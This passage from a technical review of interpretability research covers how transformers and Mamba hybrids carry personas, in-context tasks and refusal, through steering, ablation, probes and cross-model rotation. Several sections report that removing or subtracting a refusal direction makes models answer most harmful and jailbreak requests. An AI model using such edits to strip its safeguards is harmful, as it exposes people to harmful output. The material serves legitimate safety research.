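In the early and middle layers, the sum worked well. For 12 combinations in Gemma-2-2B, overwriting the last prompt token gave a median divergence of 0.0004 at layer 6 and 0.033 at layer 10. The divergence rose to 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. At the first two generated tokens, however, it was only about 0.05 at layer 14. Two Qwen2.5 models showed a similar pattern, as did a larger set of 48 combinations with longer personas.

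Xu then tried to replace the persona text with the sum. The prompt contained only "As a thoughtful person" and the task, and Xu inserted the saved sum at the last prompt token. Across 24 combinations, the median divergence from the real persona's answer was 3.05 without the insertion and 2.84 with it. Even the exact vector from the real persona run lowered the median only to 2.64, a reduction of about 13%. Inserting the sum at three to nine layers at once gave medians from 2.81 to 3.04.

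The opposite experiment gave a matching result. Xu kept the persona text, subtracted Δ_X at the last prompt token, and looked for words typical of the persona in an 80-token answer, such as "redundancy" for a software engineer or "symptoms" for a doctor. Normally 16 of the 24 answers contained at least one. After the subtraction 15 did, but with no persona text in the prompt, only one did. (Overwriting with the sum gave 14, which is weak support for the sum, since even removing the persona's effect at that token hardly lowered the count.)

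Xu concludes that the model keeps attending to the persona text as it writes. The experiments did not test this by blocking that attention, but part of the conclusion follows from the architecture, since the KV cache is a transformer's only memory. It is less certain that the model attends to the persona's own tokens. The task comes after the persona in the prompt, so the keys and values of the task's tokens may already contain information about the persona. Blocking attention to the persona's tokens alone, only while the model writes its reply, would distinguish the two possibilities.

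### Heads that control style

If the model reads the persona from its cache, it must do so through some of its attention heads. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for heads that control personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their six personas were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a chronic loser. For each persona, they used five system prompts (standing instructions at the top of a conversation) that demand the trait and five neutral ones, and asked the same 20 questions with each prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two sets of prompts.

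They computed these vectors in the residual stream and at the points where the attention layers and the MLPs write to it. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The persona vector in the residual stream changed direction gradually through the lower layers. It then turned sharply at one attention layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and kept nearly the same direction afterward. Adding the persona vector to the output of that attention layer greatly strengthened the trait, whereas adding it to the output of an MLP had very little effect.

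An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so its persona vector v is also a sum, v₁ + v₂ + … + v_H, with one term for each head. Izawa and colleagues scored head i by the dot product of its term with the total:

sᵢ = vᵢ · v

The scores add up to the squared length of v, so each one measures how much its head contributes to the layer's persona vector. In each model, three heads had high scores for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen's layer 20, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

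Izawa and colleagues showed by ablation that Qwen relies on heads of this kind to express a prompted persona. They kept the trait-inducing prompts in place and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19 as well. The personas faded quickly, while the coherence of the text and the model's score on a general knowledge test held steady. Removing random heads did not have this effect. Because the ablation also included heads in layers 15 and 19, the personas may depend on more than the three heads in layer 20.

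Steering the heads also worked well. Izawa and colleagues measured how strongly they could induce or suppress a trait while keeping coherence at 80 out of 100 or higher, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For inducing humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. Across the six personas and both directions, steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama came when inducing the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas.

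In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Izawa and colleagues found style modulation heads in several attention layers rather than mainly in one. The concentration in a single layer may therefore be specific to the two smaller models.

### How a refusal vector takes effect

Refusal, unlike the personas above, is usually a trained disposition. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) examines how a steering vector turns refusal on and off in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The main vector is the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding it at every token makes the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes them comply with most harmful ones.

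A steering vector could influence an attention head by changing the queries and keys, which determine the tokens the head attends to, or by changing the values, which determine what the head writes. To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering alongside the steered model at every step, saved the unsteered model's attention weights, and made the steered model use them. They did the same with the values. In another test, they removed the vector's direct contribution to the values but left any indirect influence through earlier layers. They also tested removing its direct contribution to the MLPs. They measured how much each intervention reduced the steering effect on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

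| Intervention | Average loss of steering effect (percentage points) | Range across models and request types |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the attention weights | 8.8 | 3 to 15 |
| Freeze the values | 64.0 | 47 to 96 |
| Remove the vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.0 | 17 to 86 |
| Remove the vector's direct contribution to the MLPs | 45.2 | 23 to 76 |

Within attention, the refusal steering vector works almost entirely by changing what the heads write. But the last two rows are nearly equal, so this result is not evidence that steering works through attention rather than through the MLPs.

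The small effect of freezing the attention weights is partly a consequence of adding the same vector everywhere. Suppose a head gives weight aⱼ to token j, whose value is vⱼ. Ignoring the rescaling that a model applies before each layer, steering shifts every value by the same amount u. The weights add up to one, so the output of the head becomes:

Σⱼ aⱼ(vⱼ + u) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + u

The head writes the extra u whichever tokens it attends to. It doesn't need to attend to earlier tokens, because the current token already contains the steering vector. These results therefore show how attention heads respond to a refusal signal, but not that the KV cache carries the signal from earlier text.

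The extra u often has a recognisable meaning. Cheng and colleagues compared it with the vectors the model uses to choose output words. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, the closest matches included "prohibition" and "forbidding", even when the steering vector matched no meaningful words.

They also traced the connections between components that pass on the steering effect. Between 8% and 11% of the connections above the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect. In Gemma and Llama, they trained two more refusal vectors by different methods. All three vectors relied on largely the same connections, although the vectors were not very similar. The route from a refusal vector to a refusal therefore seems fairly stable in these models.

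### The step from transformers to hybrids

None of these models has a recurrent state, so their reliance on the KV cache does not show which memory a hybrid would use for a persona.

Xu's attempt to replace the persona text with a vector would probably fail in a hybrid model, whether the attention cache or the recurrent state carried the persona. The neutral prompt would leave traces in both, and a vector inserted at one token would not fully correct either. Such a failure would therefore not be evidence that attention carries the persona.

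The style modulation heads are more relevant. A hybrid's attention layers work the same way as a transformer's, so they could well contain similar heads. But such a head might get the persona from a lower recurrent layer rather than from the KV cache. If that layer read the persona from its state and wrote it into the residual stream, the head could pick it up at the current token, as the heads in Cheng and colleagues' experiments picked up the refusal vector. Removing the head would then weaken the persona even though the recurrent state had carried it. This would fit Afendulev and colleagues' split-prefill results, in which the KV cache alone preserved less of the persona than the recurrent state alone did in every model tested except the two larger Falcon-H1 models.

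### Function vectors in Hymba and Zamba2

Given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a language model will usually answer "Lima", although the prompt never states the task. Picking up a task from examples in this way is called in-context learning. According to *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), Eric Todd and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads in the middle layers of transformers encodes the task. The sum of these heads' average outputs, called a function vector, can make the model perform the task without any examples.

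*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) looked for the same kind of head in two hybrids and several other models. Hymba-1.5B is a parallel hybrid with 32 layers, each with 25 attention heads and a Mamba component that the paper treats as one head. Zamba2-1.2B is sequential, with 37 Mamba-2 layers of 64 heads each and 6 attention layers of 32 heads each. Attention heads therefore make up 96% of the heads in Hymba but 7.5% in Zamba2.

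They scored each head by its average indirect effect, which measures how much the head's usual output on a task can restore the right answer when the examples are misleading.

1. For each task t, the model reads a set Pₜ of prompts with ten correct examples each. The researchers average the output of head j in layer l at the last token.
2. They then shuffle the examples so that the questions no longer match the answers.
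3. While the model reads a shuffled prompt, they replace the output of that one head with its average from step 1 and record how much the model's score for the correct answer changes.

In symbols, the average output is:

āₗⱼ(t) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ aₗⱼ(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

The effect on one shuffled prompt p̃ with correct answer y is:

CIE(l, j, p̃) = f(p̃ with aₗⱼ set to āₗⱼ(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

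Here f(p̃)[y] is the model's score for the answer y, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. The average indirect effect is the mean over all the shuffled prompts P̃ₜ for a task, and then over all the tasks T:

AIE(l, j) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σ CIE(l, j, p̃)

Suppose that inserting a head's average output raises the score of "Lima" by 1.5 on one prompt and the score of another capital by 0.5 on a second prompt. The head's mean effect on the capitals task is then 1.0. If it has no effect on a second task, such as finding antonyms, its average over the two tasks is 0.5. The measure therefore favours heads that help with many tasks over those that specialise in one.

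### The effects of steering and ablation

Wang and colleagues used 17 retrieval tasks and 16 comprehension tasks. The retrieval tasks, such as naming capitals or translating single words, mostly require knowledge already in the model's weights. The comprehension tasks, such as detecting hate speech, require the model to interpret a passage in the prompt.

They first removed the examples from the prompt and added each top-scoring head's average output to its normal output at the last token. On the retrieval tasks, steering the attention heads improved both hybrids' answers considerably, while steering the Mamba heads improved them only slightly. On the comprehension tasks, steering the Mamba heads consistently made both models worse. In Zamba2, the harm was so large that steering both kinds of head together gave worse results than steering randomly chosen lower-scoring heads, although steering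 the attention heads alone still helped.

Zamba2 is the more persuasive case because so few of its heads are attention heads. In Hymba, the attention heads outnumber the Mamba heads by 25 to one, so their larger total effect is less surprising.

Wang and colleagues also ablated the top-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages across tasks. They report broadly similar results to steering, but the pattern was less clear in Hymba. On the retrieval tasks, steering only Hymba's attention heads did not work as well as steering both its attention and Mamba heads. When they ablated one head at a time on prompts with correct examples, ablating the Mamba head in the first layer always caused the largest drop in performance. On the comprehension tasks, ablating attention heads reduced performance more.

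The first-layer result does not show that this Mamba head stores the task. Every later layer receives the head's output, so the head may do basic processing that the model needs for almost anything. Still, the result rules out the conclusion that Hymba's recurrent component is unimportant for in-context learning.

Zamba2's comprehension results deserve less weight, because the model showed almost no in-context learning on those tasks for the researchers to locate. Giving it 16 correct examples raised its comprehension score only from 34.5 to 35.0 out of 100, while its score on the retrieval tasks rose from 25.0 to 62.6.

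### Could the method overlook recurrent layers?

A purely recurrent Mamba-2 model learned from examples without any attention. On the retrieval tasks, 16 examples raised its score from 20.5 to 60.7. But steering its top-scoring heads hardly helped, so adding average head outputs does not reproduce well whatever the model uses to represent the task.

Zamba2's recurrent layers are also Mamba-2 layers. Their weak response to steering could therefore mean that attention handles the task in the hybrid, or that steering works poorly on Mamba-2. Wang and colleagues suggest that each Mamba-2 head may be too small to hold much information about a task on its own. A pure Mamba model did respond to steering, so Hymba, which has Mamba components, is the fairer test of the method. The recurrent component also seemed to matter more in Hymba.

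Group averages can also hide effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026), a separate project on Pythia transformers, found that some task-sensitive heads support the correct answer while others suppress it. In one setting, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct answer by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left it almost unchanged. Some heads that suppressed the correct answer on one task supported it on another.

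The hybrids' Mamba heads could contain a similar mixture. If so, some heads could have larger effects than their small combined effect suggests, and averaging over 17 tasks could make the combined effect look smaller still. Reporting each recurrent head's effect on each task separately would show whether this is happening.

### From tasks to personas

Personas may work differently from tasks, even if attention heads hold most of the task information in these hybrids. A function vector specifies which operation the model should perform on the next item, such as finding a capital, and the task needs only one correct word. A persona has to influence word choice throughout the reply, whatever the question. The retrieval tasks also depend on matching a question to a specific answer, which may favour attention for reasons that don't apply to style.

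Hymba-1.5B and Zamba2-1.2B are also small base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Instruction training could change how a model handles a persona description. Because these models lack that training, the results also provide little evidence about trained dispositions such as refusal.

Wang and colleagues changed the outputs of heads at the last token, after each layer had already read from its memory, but they did not clear, replace or edit the recurrent state itself. That state could have carried information about the examples into the residual stream at earlier tokens, where attention layers then stored it in their caches. If so, the attention heads would have large effects at the last token partly because the recurrent layers had supplied this information earlier.

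These results are therefore compatible with the state-swap experiments on answer language. A hybrid could use attention to pick up a task from examples while using its recurrent state to keep answering in German.

### A direct test on persona

The most direct test would extend state-swap to personas in instruction-tuned hybrids. Researchers could write a description of a pirate and a neutral description of the same length, have the model read each separately, and pair each KV cache with each recurrent state. None of the four combinations would have an empty memory. The model would then answer ordinary questions, and a judge would record how often it talked like a pirate.

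Let s(K, R) be the share of pirate answers when the KV cache comes from description K and the recurrent state from description R, with P for pirate and N for neutral. The contribution of each memory is then:

Attention effect = ½ [s(P, N) − s(N, N) + s(P, P) − s(N, P)]

Recurrent effect = ½ [s(N, P) − s(N, N) + s(P, P) − s(P, N)]

Suppose the model talks like a pirate 5% of the time with two neutral memories, 15% with only the pirate cache, 65% with only the pirate state and 75% with both. The attention effect is then 10 percentage points and the recurrent effect is 60. If the persona instead appeared 75% of the time with both pirate memories but only 5% with either one, each effect would average 35 points, and neither memory would be enough alone. Comparing these four conditions would be especially informative for Falcon-H1-7B, where split-prefill could not show whether the persona needs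 both memories.

A second version could use a wizard as well as the pirate, so that the two memories conflict. The judge should be able to answer "pirate", "wizard" or "neither", since the conflict might lead the model to produce no recognisable persona.

The software fault that silently discards a restored recurrent state would be particularly misleading here, because every answer would follow the KV cache and seem to support the attention view perfectly. Taking both memories from the same description would not expose the fault, because the cache alone might be enough to produce the right persona. Afendulev and colleagues therefore recommend running their check on the restored state in the same code that produces the reported results.

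A state swap would identify which memory carries the persona, but not which heads express it. To find those heads, researchers could apply the scoring method of Izawa and colleagues to both the attention heads and the recurrent heads of the same hybrid. They could then remove the highest-scoring heads of each kind during the swap, and remove randomly chosen heads as a control. If the persona normally followed the recurrent state but disappeared when they removed a few attention heads, the recurrent state would be carrying the persona and the attention heads would be expressing it as style.

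## The view that both kinds of layer write one shared direction

A recurrent layer could pass any persona it retrieved from its state to a later attention head only through the residual stream. The shared-direction view builds on this constraint and holds that attention layers and recurrent layers add the same vector to the residual stream, and that the behaviour depends on how much of this vector is present, regardless of which layers added it.

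The main evidence concerns refusal. Arditi and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) traced refusal in transformers to one direction in the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan (*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, 2026) looked for the same direction in models with little or no attention. They worked mostly on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which consists entirely of Mamba layers, unlike the Falcon-H1 hybrids, and compared it with the transformers Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the recurrent model RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2-7B. They conclude that refusal is the same representation in all of these models and that only the best place to read it differs.

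### Harm inside a Mamba layer

The direction u is the usual difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length one. Bosco and Srinivasan estimate u separately for each layer and each place within that layer.

Falcon-Mamba's layers use the original Mamba update, which is slightly different from Mamba-2's:

Sₜ = exp(Δₜ A) Sₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ Sₜ + D xₜ

The step size Δₜ sets both how fast the old state fades and how strongly the layer writes the current token. The input selection Bₜ acts as the key and the readout selection Cₜ as the query. The matrices A and D stay fixed after training. The skip term D xₜ goes from input to output without passing through the state S. A gate and a final linear map then produce the mixer output, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

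Bosco and Srinivasan trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests at each of these points. They report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect). The test requests were matched in wording and length, and a probe given only such surface features scored 0.54. The probes scored 0.95 on the step size, 0.79 on the input selection, 0.78 on the readout selection and 0.99 on the mixer output.

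The step size, which controls how strongly Falcon-Mamba writes each token into its state, carries information about harm, as its high score shows. Replacing it with a constant average left harm perfectly readable at the mixer output, and the model refused 23 of 24 harmful requests, compared with 22 before. Refusal therefore does not depend on the information in the step size, although 24 requests are too few to rule out a small effect.

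### Matching two models by rotation

The numbers in one model's activation vectors have no fixed relation to those in another's, so Bosco and Srinivasan needed a map between the two models' activation spaces. They gave both models the same harmful and harmless requests and stored the activations as the columns of two matrices, X_s for the source model and X_t for the target.

A flexible linear map W can stretch some directions and shrink others to make W X_s resemble X_t. It might therefore build the target's refusal direction out of unrelated material in the source. The stricter alternative is an orthogonal Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the space:

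R = argmin ‖R X_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The solution is R = U Vᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition X_t X_sᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) traces the method to a 1966 paper and notes its use in aligning word meanings across languages. Suppose two requests have perpendicular vectors in one model and vectors 30 degrees apart in the other. A flexible map can take each vector exactly to its counterpart, but a rotation cannot, because it preserves lengths and angles.

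In practice the map was slightly less rigid. Bosco and Srinivasan first rescaled each dimension of both spaces, because activation scales differ between architectures. Zamba2's vectors also have fewer dimensions than Llama's (3,584 against 4,096), so the map into Zamba2 has to drop some.

A harm probe trained on Llama and rotated into Falcon-Mamba scored 1.00, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The score fell to 0.33 when the rotation was fitted on mismatched requests. Rotated probes also scored 1.00 in Zamba2 and RWKV-6, compared with 0.52 and 0.43 when the rotation was fitted on mismatched requests.

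Because perfect scores leave little room for comparison, they also held out one category of harm at a time, such as privacy or discrimination, and fitted both the probes and the rotation on the other seven. On discrimination, the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the rotated one 0.75. Across the eight categories, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99.

To test for a causal effect, Bosco and Srinivasan removed the rotated direction from the target model's activations while the model processed plain harmful requests. As a control, they applied the same map to a random direction and removed its component along the refusal direction. The table gives the share of requests that the model answered harmfully, according to the automated judge Llama-Guard-3-8B.

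| Model and site | Source model | Unchanged | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, mixer output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, mixer output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

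In Falcon-Mamba the effect is clearly specific to the refusal direction. It looks less specific in RWKV-6, where a random direction also has a large effect, but this may be partly due to the judge's errors. Human raters found harmful answers in only 1 of 17 samples from the random condition, compared with 17 of 28 for the refusal direction.

### How much the rotation proves

A rotation fitted on harmful and harmless requests together will line up the two models' harm directions almost automatically. Suppose that, after centring, each activation is roughly +d/2 for a harmful request and −d/2 for a harmless one, plus unrelated variation. With n requests, half of each kind:

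X_t X_sᵀ ≈ (n/4) d_t d_sᵀ

The largest component of this matrix links the source direction d_s to the target direction d_t, so R rotates d_s onto d_t even if the two spaces have nothing else in common. Consistent with this, the rotated direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction and 1.00 with RWKV-6's (a cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way). Removing the rotated direction is therefore nearly the same as removing the model's own, which gave 41.5% in Falcon-Mamba.

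The controls don't rule this out. The near-chance score for mismatched requests suggests that the shuffle paired harmful requests with harmless ones, which would destroy the contrast. Pairing each harmful request with a different harmful one would be a better control. Bosco and Srinivasan also argue that a map that had only found the target's refusal direction could not carry information about which categories are hard for the target. But a probe along the target's own direction would make much the same mistakes as the target's own probe, so the high correlation fits both explanations. Fitting the rotation only on requests unrelated to harm, then using it to transfer the refusal direction, would distinguish the two explanations.

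Their experiment with scarce labels is better evidence that the models share more than a simple contrast. They compared a direction carried over from Llama with one fitted directly in Falcon-Mamba, using between 4 and 64 labelled requests for each. They tested both on a category of harm absent from those requests. Llama's direction did better at every number of labels, by 0.032 to 0.046 in AUROC. With 64 labels and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 74.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 62.8% for Falcon-Mamba's own direction. So Llama's direction contains some information about harm that is also valid in Falcon-Mamba. But this experiment used the flexible map, so it does not show that a rotation is enough.

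The similarity does not seem to extend to personas. Bosco and Srinivasan also measured the direction that a roleplay prompt adds to the activations. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba and −0.49 in RWKV-6, but +0.65 and +0.74 in the residual streams of Llama and Mistral. It was close to zero at the transformers' attention outputs. A rotation preserves angles, so no single rotation could map both directions from Llama's residual stream to Falcon-Mamba's mixer output. The rescaling makes this comparison inexact, but it would have to reverse the cosine's sign to explain the difference.

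### Recognising harm and refusing

The direction is a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so it could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with Mamba-2 layers, represents harm without being disposed to refuse. It rarely refuses anything, yet a probe at its mixer output separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Strengthening the direction did not make the model refuse at any strength that left its text fluent.

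Work on transformers also separates harm from refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the directions for harm and refusal in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the signal for harm in a multilingual model peaked in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to that signal and was largest in the late layers.

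*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse. Before post-training, attention outputs already carried a strong harmfulness signal. Afterwards, most of the signal for refusing came from the MLPs.

Different architectures may therefore share mainly an ability to recognize harm. Training on large amounts of human text encourages any model to learn this, with or without attention. Whether the model then refuses depends on its later training.

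### Estimating a direction and applying it

Bosco and Srinivasan found that the direction works best when they estimate it at a write site. When they strengthened a direction estimated in the residual stream, the model often produced broken text. But activations in the residual stream are much larger than the output a layer adds to it (7.8 times larger in Falcon-Mamba and 27.9 times in Mistral), so an intervention of the same size is relatively weaker there. The difference in results could come from where they intervened, the relative strength of the intervention, or the direction itself.

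The researchers used a matched-magnitude control to separate these possibilities, adding a vector of the same length in three conditions. The requests came with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing, and almost all of the requests succeeded without intervention. The table shows the share that still succeeded when the researchers strengthened the refusal direction.

| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
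|---|---|---|---|
| write site | write site | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| write site | residual stream | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| residual stream | residual stream | 100.0% | 48.0% |

With the same direction, the place of the push made no clear difference. Changing the place of estimation did. (The 100% does not mean that Falcon-Mamba gave a hundred useful answers, since the judge also counts broken text as a success.)

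The first two rows must match in Falcon-Mamba because a layer there adds its mixer output y to the residual stream h, and (y + αu) + h is the same vector as (h + y) + αu. In Mistral, an MLP comes between the two places where αu is added, so the result is more informative. The two conditions were statistically indistinguishable at the chosen strength but sometimes differed at other strengths.

A direction estimated in the residual stream is probably worse because it is a sum. Leaving aside the token's starting vector, its mean difference at layer L is:

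d_L = Σ (mean difference in the output of layer l), summed over l < L

The residual-stream direction mixes the contributions of all the lower layers, including differences of topic or wording that have little to do with refusal. Steering along it can still work if the push is small. In Llama, a small push cut successful jailbreaks from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text fluent, which fits the earlier results on transformers.

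This control matters for the question of storage because, if a direction works equally well wherever the researchers add it, its success at a recurrent layer's output does not show that the layer normally supplies it. Bosco and Srinivasan report figures from this control only for Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, not for Zamba2.

### Refusal in Zamba2

*The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) describes Zamba2 as a stack of Mamba-2 layers with two alternating attention blocks. The model reuses these blocks' weights at different depths. In the 7B version, attention runs at 13 of the 81 layers.

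In this model, removing the refusal direction has most of its effect at the Mamba output, where harmful answers rose from 8.9% to 93.3%, far above the 22.8% for a random direction. At the attention output they rose only to 16.7%, and the 95% confidence interval (11.9% to 22.8%) overlaps with that of the random control (5.5% to 14.0%). Each figure comes from 180 requests over three runs.

Strengthening the direction, by contrast, produced refusals at either site, and if anything did so more readily at the attention output. With a detector that switched the intervention on only for harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate fell from 31.7% to 0.0% at the attention output and to 5.0% at the Mamba output. Without the detector, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 11% to 99% at the attention output and to 63% at the Mamba output.

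Redundancy could explain why adding a refusal signal at the attention outputs can cause refusal, while removing it there does little to stop refusal. If many layers write the signal, adding enough of it anywhere will produce a refusal, but removing it from a few attention outputs leaves the other layers' contributions in place. This fits the shared-direction view well. However, the attention result did not carry over to the smaller Zamba2-2.7B, where Bosco and Srinivasan found no strength at the attention output that both raised refusal and kept the text fluent. Strengthening the signal at the Mamba output had a modest effect in that model, cutting successful jailbreaks from 98.3% to 81.7%.

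In the 7B model, the Mamba output has the largest causal effect but is a poor place to detect harm. A probe there flagged every harmless request in a jailbreak template as harmful, even after training on such examples. The same training eliminated these errors in the probe at the attention output.

The two Zamba2 results also do not test the view's central claim. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted separate rotations into the attention output and the Mamba output. A rotation can turn any direction into any other, so two successful rotations do not show that attention and Mamba layers write the same direction. Bosco and Srinivasan report no direct comparison of the two directions. A parallel hybrid such as Falcon-H1 would be the best model for that comparison, because its attention and Mamba components sit at the same depth.

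### Layer counts and wiring

Zamba2 has far more Mamba than attention layers, so they should supply most of any signal that all layers contribute to equally. Bosco and Srinivasan measured the harm direction's size at each site relative to the typical activation there. It averaged 0.37 for Mamba and 0.28 for attention. They multiplied each average by the number of layers of that type, which they counted as 68 and 13, and got totals of about 24.9 for Mamba and 3.6 for attention.

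On this count, Mamba makes up 84% of the layers and supplies 87% of the signal, so the two kinds of layer contribute fairly similar amounts per layer. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the difference in totals may explain the larger effect at the Mamba output, but they don't claim to have tested this.

The number of Mamba layers does not explain the result of the removal experiment very well, because the listed settings show that the experiment acted on only four of the 68, along with five attention layers. Those four Mamba layers are lower in the stack than the attention layers, so a change there passes through more of the model. The researchers also tuned the strength of the removal at the Mamba output but tried only one strength at the attention output. Using that same strength at the Mamba output still gave 60.0%, against 5.0% for a random direction, so the tuning alone does not account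 for the gap. But the activations at the two sites may differ in size, so equal strengths may not be equally disruptive.

Zamba2's unusual wiring makes the comparison harder still. In most hybrids, an attention layer adds its output directly to the residual stream. Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *Zamba*, give a different rule for the original Zamba model:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Mamba(LN(xₗ + yₗ))

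Here x is the residual stream, y is the output of the attention block, and LN is a rescaling step. The attention output enters only the input of the next Mamba layer, so it reaches the residual stream only through that layer. The code for Zamba2 in vLLM, a program for running language models, uses the same arrangement, but it first passes the attention output through an MLP with no residual connection around it.

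A refusal signal from attention must therefore pass through an MLP and a Mamba layer before the rest of the model can use it. Removing it at the attention output may have little effect because these later steps transform it, or because they can compute refusal from other information. Conversely, a Mamba output may contain a signal that attention retrieved. Because of this wiring, Zamba2's attention output is not a write site in the same sense as Llama's, although the strengthening results show that attention can still have an effect.

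Another difference from hybrids such as Qwen3.5 is that Zamba2 reuses the weights of its two attention blocks, each at several depths. This may leave the blocks less room to specialise in refusal. According to vLLM's code, each use of a block still has its own KV cache.

### Why a Mamba output is not a recurrent state

Even a clean effect at Zamba2's Mamba output would not show that refusal is stored in the recurrent state, because that output also includes the skip term D xₜ, which bypasses the state. In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan estimated a refusal direction from the skip term alone and strengthened it there. Successful jailbreaks fell from 100.0% to 17.5% and nearly all of the text remained fluent, although refusals of harmless requests that sounded alarming rose from 13.3% to 43.3%.

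The skip term evidently contains a usable refusal direction, but normal refusals don't necessarily depend on it. The layer adds the skip term to what it reads from the state, so adding the same vector to either one gives the same sum. The skip term is also not completely cut off from earlier text, as Bosco and Srinivasan suggest. In a Mamba layer, xₜ has already passed through the short convolution, which mixes in neighbouring tokens. It also comes from a residual stream to which lower layers have added what they read from their own states.

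Glorioso and colleagues point out in their Zamba paper that a Mamba layer's gate and linear maps can also process each token separately, as an MLP does in a transformer. MLPs matter for refusal in transformers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that transplanting MLP weights from models that refuse into versions without safety training restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as transplanting attention weights. Bosco and Srinivasan also found a usable refusal direction at the MLP outputs of Llama and Mistral.

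Zamba2's Mamba outputs may therefore matter for refusal because the layers' weights turn a recognised harm into a refusal at the current token. The information about the request could then come from the KV cache, the recurrent state or both. Falcon-Mamba has no KV cache, so its recurrent state has to carry that information to the reply. In Zamba2, the KV cache could carry it instead. Bosco and Srinivasan changed the outputs of Zamba2's layers without clearing or swapping either memory, so their experiment does not show which one carries the information.

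## The view that a disposition is a self-sustaining pattern of activity

A vector in the residual stream exists at only one token, so a persona lasts only if the model keeps producing its direction. On the attractor view, the model's own activity sustains that direction. Once the model starts talking like a pirate, for example, its internal state at each token leads to a similar state at the next, and small disturbances die away.

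The theory comes from neuroscience and the mathematics of dynamical systems. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from animals and small recurrent networks.

### Point attractors

In any system whose next state depends on its present one, xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ), a fixed point is a state x* that F leaves unchanged, so F(x*) = x*. It is a point attractor if the system also moves back to it from every nearby state. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it.

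The standard example is a model of memory that John Hopfield popularised in 1982. Each neuron is active (+1) or inactive (−1), and a weight wᵢⱼ, the same in both directions, connects each pair. To store a pattern ξ, the network sets wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ, which is positive for neurons that agree in the pattern and negative for those that differ. The neurons then update one at a time, as *In Search of Dispersed Memories* describes, each taking the sign of its total input:

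xᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Hopfield's energy function, which *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* uses in a biological application, assigns a number to every state:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

If a neuron with total input h changes its value, the energy falls by 2|h|. Because the energy never rises and the network has finitely many states, the network must eventually stop changing.

Suppose six neurons store the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), which has energy −15. The network starts at (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1), which has the first and last entries wrong and an energy of +1.

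- The first neuron's input is 3, so it switches to +1 and the energy falls to −5.
- The last neuron's input is −5, so it switches to −1 and the energy falls to −15.
- Every other neuron already agrees with its input, so the network stays at the stored pattern.

With four entries wrong, the network would instead settle at the opposite pattern, (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same energy although nobody stored it. *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* calls such unintended resting states spurious attractors. If personas worked like this, a model could settle into a persona that no prompt or training example had described.

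### Lines and rings

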